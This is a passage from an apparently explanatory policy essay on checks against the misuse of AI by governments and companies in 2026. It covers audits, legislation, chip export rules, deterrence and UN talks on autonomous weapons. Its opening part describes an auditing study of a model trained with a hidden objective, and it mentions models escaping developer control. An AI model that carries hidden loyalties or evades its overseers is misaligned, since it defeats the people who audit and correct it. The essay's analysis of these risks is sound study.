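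Auditors can look for secret loyalties directly, but their success depends heavily on what they may examine. If a model behaves well until it reads a particular eight-digit code, an auditor who tries a million of the 100 million possible codes at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Access to the training data helps much more. In an experiment that Forethought cites, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could study the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. However, researchers had planted this objective for practice, and a company chief with a large technical lead might hide one better.

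Auditors also need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. Forethought suggests storing a digital fingerprint of the weights in several safe places, since any change to the weights would change the fingerprint. The leading companies accept some outside checks. OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supported yearly independent audits and "effective shutdown controls", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But an auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason not to look too closely, and the government decides who can inspect a classified system.

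Whistleblowers can reveal what an audit misses if the law protects them from dismissal and prosecution and gives them somewhere safe to report. This check weakens as AI replaces staff. Forethought suggests that AI systems could alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Such alerts might be false alarms or leak real military secrets, so they would have to go to people outside the chain of command who have security clearance, such as legislators from both parties.

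The White House has intervened in how companies respond to Congress. In late 2026 President Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House of any congressional request for information about their government work and to handle the request jointly with the White House, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*.

### Asking the public

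Citizens could also help write the rules that companies train their models to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes a 2023 attempt at this by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, used a website to vote on statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers kept statements that had support in both. This excluded statements that put the common good above individual rights, or the reverse.

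The researchers turned the surviving statements into a list of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. They trained one model on the public's list and another on the company's. The two models did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. So ordinary people can write usable rules for a model without making it less capable.

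Anthropic chose the participants, the question and the method, and could have ignored the answer. The trial also dealt with how a chatbot should talk to its users, not with whether the police should be allowed to use one to search the country's messages.

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and debate for several weekends, have taken on divisive questions. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion. Parliament called a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without a filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. An assembly on AI would have power only if a law obliged the government to hold a vote on its recommendations, or at least to answer them publicly.

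### Europe's laws and their exemptions

The European Union's legal limits on AI surveillance go further than those of the United States. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, bans systems that score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or camera footage. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child or stopping a terrorist attack, and normally need advance approval from a judge or another independent authority. The rules are looser when police use it on recorded video.

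The EU's AI Act does not cover AI that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover systems that are also used for ordinary police work, which makes the exemption harder to abuse. But a government could build a separate system for its intelligence service and define threats to national security broadly. Companies that use a banned system risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies.

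The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, though a signature alone doesn't oblige a country to carry out a treaty. Countries that join must take measures to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. This addresses the danger of a takeover more directly than anything in the AI Act does. But the treaty excludes national defence, and countries need not apply it to national security, although their national security work must still respect human rights and democratic processes. The treaty has no court of its own and relies on countries to report on their own compliance.

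Both texts therefore leave the most dangerous government uses to national law. The US defense bills would directly cover the Pentagon, whereas the European texts leave out the military, but the bills had not become law as of early December 2026.

### What Congress had before it in December 2026

The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version that month in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The House bill would order the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to AI that recommends or influences decisions to use force. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, complains that the House bill lacks the Senate version's stronger requirements for human control. Negotiators are working on a compromise. Greenberg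 Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that both bills expire if Congress doesn't pass a compromise by January 3, 2027.

Other proposals deal with the companies. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer, and in October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The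 department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could stop the model.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, this would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accuses Anthropic of fearing enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also finds the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly on rule-making and emergency shutdown powers. But Bullock adds that those powers would be the easiest for a president who disliked a particular company to abuse.

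Bullock's point is strong after the events of June. If the draft had been law, the Commerce Department would probably have needed a judge's order to force Fable 5 off the market. The critics are also right that waiting for a judge could be disastrous if a model were already helping someone attack hospitals. An emergency order that lapsed after a few days unless a judge extended it would partly address both concerns.

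The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. State laws are a useful check because the president can't repeal them and state officials enforce them. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Like the licensing rules that Amodei proposed in June, Anthropic's draft does not make a government's abuse of a model a reason to block it.

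### If a president wants the checks gone

| Check | What it requires | Whom it binds | Who could remove it | How it is likely to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on domestic use of autonomous weapons | People carry out any use of force at home | The military, and police if the law names them | Congress | One officer approves targets for hundreds of drones |
| Warrant rule for purchased data | A judge's approval before buying | The agencies the law covers | Congress, or officials who reinterpret it in secret | Nobody learns of the purchase |
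| Directive 3000.09 | Reviews and "appropriate" human judgment | The Pentagon | The defense secretary | Vague wording and too few staff |
| Judicial off switch | Judges can disable the machines | Commanders of an automated force | Whoever controls the software | The signal doesn't arrive, or nobody brings a case |
| Law-following AI | The model refuses illegal orders | Whoever uses the model | Anyone able to retrain it | The model accepts the ruler's view of the law |
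| Several suppliers | Independent companies build critical systems | Government buyers | The department that buys them | All the suppliers rely on one model |
| Audits for secret loyalty | Access to weights, training data and code | AI companies | Whoever grants the access | The auditor sees too little or depends on the company |
| Whistleblower protection | Safe channels and no retaliation | Companies and agencies | Congress, or officials who don't enforce it | Few employees remain to notice |
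| Public input | Citizens help to write the rules | Nobody, unless a law says so | The company or government that asked | The sponsor ignores the answer |

A determined president could quickly remove any check that exists only inside the executive branch, such as Directive 3000.09. Forethought hoped that contracts would last longer, because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself, but the Anthropic dispute shows that it can instead punish the supplier and buy from another.

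Statutes are harder to remove, but the executive can easily disobey them. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has refused to follow some of Congress's recent instructions on defense and denied that Congress has the authority to limit its power. Congress can't enforce a statute itself, so it would have to cut off money, hold hearings or impeach. Cutting off money is probably the most useful, because even an automated army needs new parts, electricity and data centres. Congress could make funding for autonomous weapons expire each year unless independent inspectors certified that the off switch still worked.

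Checks are most likely to survive when someone outside the executive already holds something the president needs or can't easily destroy. For example, a court might hold the keys to a weapon, a second supplier might have equally good models, or a state prosecutor might have copies of the records. A president could still try to seize these, but only openly and with other people's help. Forethought adds that even checks that a president could remove are worth having, because many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw an easy chance.

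Limits on who commands an automated force, on its off switch and on its choice of suppliers have to be in place before the force is large enough to protect whoever controls it. Until then, the president still depends on soldiers who can refuse orders. A warrant rule can come later, and Congress can still pass one after agencies have bought the data if it also makes them delete what they hold. Even now, the votes for limits on an automated force may be hard to find. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in January, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto with every member voting.

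The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command before Congress has settled the rules. In a memo published on December 3, it set milestones for establishing the command by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the defense bills expire in January and nothing replaces them, the main limit on the new command's weapons will be a directive that the defense secretary can rewrite.

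## How could power over AI be shared between countries?

Congress can write rules for the Pentagon but not for the Chinese or Russian armed forces, and people who oppose any rules often cite the fear of falling behind them. Governments could address that fear through alliances, threats, treaties or spreading the technology more widely. Most of these plans aim to protect governments from each other, and some would leave citizens more exposed to abuse by their own government.

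### Who has the models and the chips

American companies make the most capable models, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. The supply chain involves more countries. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. The Dutch government can therefore slow China's chip industry without having a frontier model of its own, and it has done so under American pressure.

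Most other countries rent models or download them. If a hospital in Nairobi rents an American model, the US government can cut off its access, as the Fable 5 order showed in June. If the hospital downloads a Chinese model, nobody can take the copy back, but the hospital still needs chips whose sale the United States can restrict.

The size of the American lead is disputed. In September, President Trump put it at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On December 3, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the closed models on sale. Trump's figure could still be right if American companies' unreleased models are much stronger.

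### A coalition that shares chips and withholds them

Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips and chip-making machines freely and deny them to adversaries. Members would test models to compatible standards, hunt terrorists who use AI, pool intelligence, and build drones and cyberdefences together. Poorer members would get help using AI, and drug regulators might approve each other's medicines faster. The coalition would start with close allies and admit others as they met its standards, which would make staying outside steadily less attractive.

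The US government already withholds advanced chips, mostly on its own. For several years its export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but did not clearly stop them from renting time on chips elsewhere. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

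Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them need just over a year to perform 10 trillion trillion operations, the amount of training above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risks. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips to serve many customers, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Linked data centres count together, so a company can't get round the limit by splitting one job among several. The rule also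 covers training a model on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, and that the department had asked Congress for a law covering remote access.

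It also falls far short of the sharing that Amodei describes. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company in Brazil can therefore get chips more easily than a Brazilian one, even though Brazil is a democracy.

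Critics of a coalition worry that it would speed up the race it is supposed to win. Each side may regard its own build-up as defensive and the other's as a threat. Kritski and Almeida write that Washington and Beijing both see the dangers of advanced AI, but that each fears restraint would help the other. China has responded to the chip controls partly by building systems designed to work without American semiconductors. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) describes one from Huawei with 8,192 chips.

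Theory gives mixed support for chip controls. Hatz discusses a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. Chip controls could then make the world safer by widening the gap, because the leader would have more time to test its systems. But the same model suggests that spending on safety can backfire by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and nothing obliges a leader to use the extra time carefully. Amodei also has a commercial interest in chip controls, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

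A coalition of democracies also has to trust its members to remain democratic. Amodei would require them to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those proposed for the United States, yet would leave each country with full authority over its own affairs. He does not say in the essay who would judge whether a member had broken these conditions. NATO's founding treaty of 1949 refers to democracy and individual liberty, but Portugal was a dictatorship when it signed, and Greece remained a member under military rule from 1967 to 1974. The United States itself would not clearly qualify for Amodei's coalition today, because Congress has neither closed the data-broker gap nor banned the police from using fully autonomous weapons. The other members seem very unlikely to expel it, because it supplies most of their chips.

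For citizens, the entry conditions are the best part of the plan, because a government that badly wanted chips might accept a warrant rule it would never otherwise have passed. Pooled intelligence is the worst part, because allies can spy on each other's citizens in ways their own laws make difficult at home. In 2013 the Guardian reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British officials had allowed the NSA to store and analyse the phone, internet and email records of Britons not suspected of any wrongdoing.

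### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to maintain stability between rivals who don't trust each other. The three expect that no great power would let another build an AI strong enough to dominate it. The threatened state would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, and as a last resort attack its data centres or power stations. If both sides know this, neither gains from racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They advise governments to make clear what would provoke an attack and to build data centres away from cities.

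The idea has the advantage of needing no treaty or trust, but its weakness is that the threatened state has to know when to act. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could estimate the company's speed-up only roughly. A spy agency would have much less information for judging whether a rival was close to superintelligence, and from outside, a data centre training a commercial model looks much the same as one training a superintelligence. Critics including the forecaster Peter Wildeford have argued that this makes nuclear deterrence a poor comparison, because radar can detect a missile launch.

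Sabotage also delays a program less than it seems to. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. An attack on a data centre would not disable a finished model if its owner had already copied the weights elsewhere.

Hatz also describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues for the opposite use of deterrence, in which states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure. This would let rival AI powers coexist. The two proposals undermine each other, because a state that fears retaliation will hesitate to carry out the sabotage that the first one depends on.

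Neither version gives citizens any say. A government that expects saboteurs has good reason to hide its data centres, vet its engineers and classify their work, and these measures would also keep out legislators and journalists. A rival would attack a project that threatened its own position, so the threat of sabotage might protect people everywhere from a single dominant state. But the rival would probably ignore a modest system that a government used only to read its own citizens' messages.

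### Building or inspecting together

Some researchers want to revive the 1946 idea of international ownership. Hatz cites work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who accept that countries would give up much of their sovereignty but think new technologies may require something on that scale. An international laboratory would build the strongest models, and everyone else would keep their training compute below an agreed limit. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a milder precedent, because its members pool money for research but remain free to do their own.

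A joint laboratory could protect citizens if it kept the model's weights and set terms of use for its members. It could refuse to search a whole country's messages, as Anthropic tried to refuse, and no single government could ruin it by declaring it a supply-chain risk. But governments would appoint its board and might agree not to ask what each of them used the model for, and the host country could send in troops.

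A looser arrangement would leave the models with their owners and send inspectors. The table lists what inspectors could probably check, though no country has yet accepted such inspections.

| What a treaty might limit | Evidence for inspectors | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | Sales records, satellite images, power use | Smuggled chips and small sites |
| Size of a training run | Chip count, running time, logs | False logs, or more efficient methods |
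| Dangerous abilities | Tests of the model | The owner may present a weaker version |
| Human approval of attacks | Software, manuals, exercises | An update can remove it afterwards |
| Use against the owner's own citizens | Records of what officials asked | The government can classify them |

The evidence gets worse towards the bottom of the table, where citizens have most at stake. Inspectors can count chips without learning secrets. But to find out whether a ministry searches private messages, they would have to read its requests, which the ministry would call espionage. Hatz draws a related lesson from Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation, which found that rivals need a lot of trust to share complex safety technology because explaining it exposes sensitive information.

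The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up American technology to China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to work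 together so that AI "always remains under human control". Neither account defines a major military action or provides for anyone to check compliance.

### China's offer and the countries in between

China presents itself as the champion of countries that the American rules leave out. In July 2026 Xi announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding members. They include Russia, Belarus, Pakistan, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are also among the five countries on the new American licence list.

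In his speech, Xi called for open cooperation, "secure and controllable" AI, and help for developing countries, according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026). He opposed "overstretching the national security concept", an evident reference to American chip controls. China promised 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xi also wants the UN to have an important role in governing AI, although *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) notes that the new organisation is outside the UN system.

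Poorer countries have real reasons to join. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The United States, by contrast, has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* (2025). But China's principles are about fairness between countries, so a government could accept everything China offers without giving its citizens any new protection. "Controllable" AI may well mean AI that the state controls, and Chinese companies have sold surveillance systems to foreign police.

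Other countries would rather not depend on either power. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle-sized democracies should cooperate on AI so that they don't have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. France has a serious AI developer, Mistral, and Switzerland has its own model, Apertus.

The cost of independence in AI depends on whether a country wants to run models, train them or make the chips. Running 1,000 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 8,000 chips, which would cost $400 million at an assumed installed price of $50,000 each. A country the size of Portugal could afford that. Training a rival to Claude would cost many times as much, and almost no country can make the chips itself.

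Europe has done something similar with satellite navigation. It built Galileo because it didn't want to rely on America's GPS. The project began in 1999 and offered its first services in 2016. It works well, but an AI programme that took 17 years would come too late to be useful. A country can also lose access to a shared system if it leaves the group that runs it. Britain helped to pay for Galileo but lost access to the encrypted government signal when it left the EU.

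Domestic AI capacity protects a country's citizens from being cut off by foreign suppliers, but it also frees their government from suppliers that might refuse to do what it asks. A European interior ministry with its own model and chips would not have to follow Anthropic's usage policy, and only domestic law, the EU's courts and its own officials could restrain it. These checks are stronger in most of Europe than in many of the countries now buying AI.

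### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The only global talks on military AI to have produced a draft text are about autonomous weapons. They are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work on the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Their text describes what counts as such a weapon, affirms that human judgment and control are necessary to comply with international law, and restricts systems that can't comply. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version leaves out design and development,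 ethical considerations, and any mention of whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, the law of war, while earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole.

Votes in New York show how isolated the opponents are, and how the American position has moved.

| UN vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | China |
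| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Not opposed | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Abstained |

The 2023 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The 2026 resolution went further by calling for negotiations. Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea joined the United States in voting against it, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. In December 2025 the United States had also opposed a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, which passed by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Russia, Britain and France also voted against that resolution. President Biden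 had agreed with Xi a year earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The convention's review conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a treaty. The United States proposed a five-year process towards non-binding guidelines. According to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Russia also held up the agenda by objecting to the role of observers such as the EU and campaign groups.

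China's position was less clear. It abstained in October, but Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which draws on the Guardian, lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Reports also differ on France and Germany. Antena 3 lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as favouring a non-binding text, whereas IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* includes them among at least 50 countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules.

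The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise that gives government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns on international law, described the compromise as kicking the can down the road. Her view seems more accurate, because Russia and the United States keep their veto for the whole two years.

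States that want a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate their own treaty outside the Geneva talks, as states did for cluster munitions in 2008. The cluster munitions treaty has more than 100 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A ban on autonomous weapons without those three might still stigmatize the weapons and discourage suppliers, but it would not reduce the arsenals of the armies that have the most drones.

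### What a treaty leaves a government free to do at home

Even a binding agreement from Geneva might not protect protesters. A government could sign it and keep every autonomous weapon off the battlefield, but still station the same weapons in its capital. Humanitarian law applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars, and the convention expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. Human rights law instead limits the police, so it mattered that the September draft dropped the reference to international law as a whole.

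The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 offers a precedent. It lets a government's police use tear gas on its own citizens to control riots, but forbids its army to use it on enemy troops as a method of warfare. One reason for the difference is that soldiers who see gas may assume it is something deadlier and retaliate with chemical weapons.

Enforcing an AI treaty could also give a state more power. A government would need to know about every large data centre and its customers to prove that nobody on its territory was breaking a limit on training. The American chip rule already expects data centres abroad to check who owns the companies that use them. If the treaty also restricted open-weight models, citizens would lose the one kind of AI that their government can't switch off. Some of this may be worth accepting to prevent a war or an engineered plague, but the officials who negotiate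 such treaties work for the governments that would gain these powers.

International law can protect people from their own governments when it lets them complain to an outside body. Campaigners and journalists brought a case against Britain after Snowden's leaks, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the country's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. A chip-sharing coalition could require its members to accept such a court, and a government that withdrew would lose its supply of chips. But the United States and China, which would have to agree to any serious arrangement, do not let their citizens take complaints to an international human rights court.
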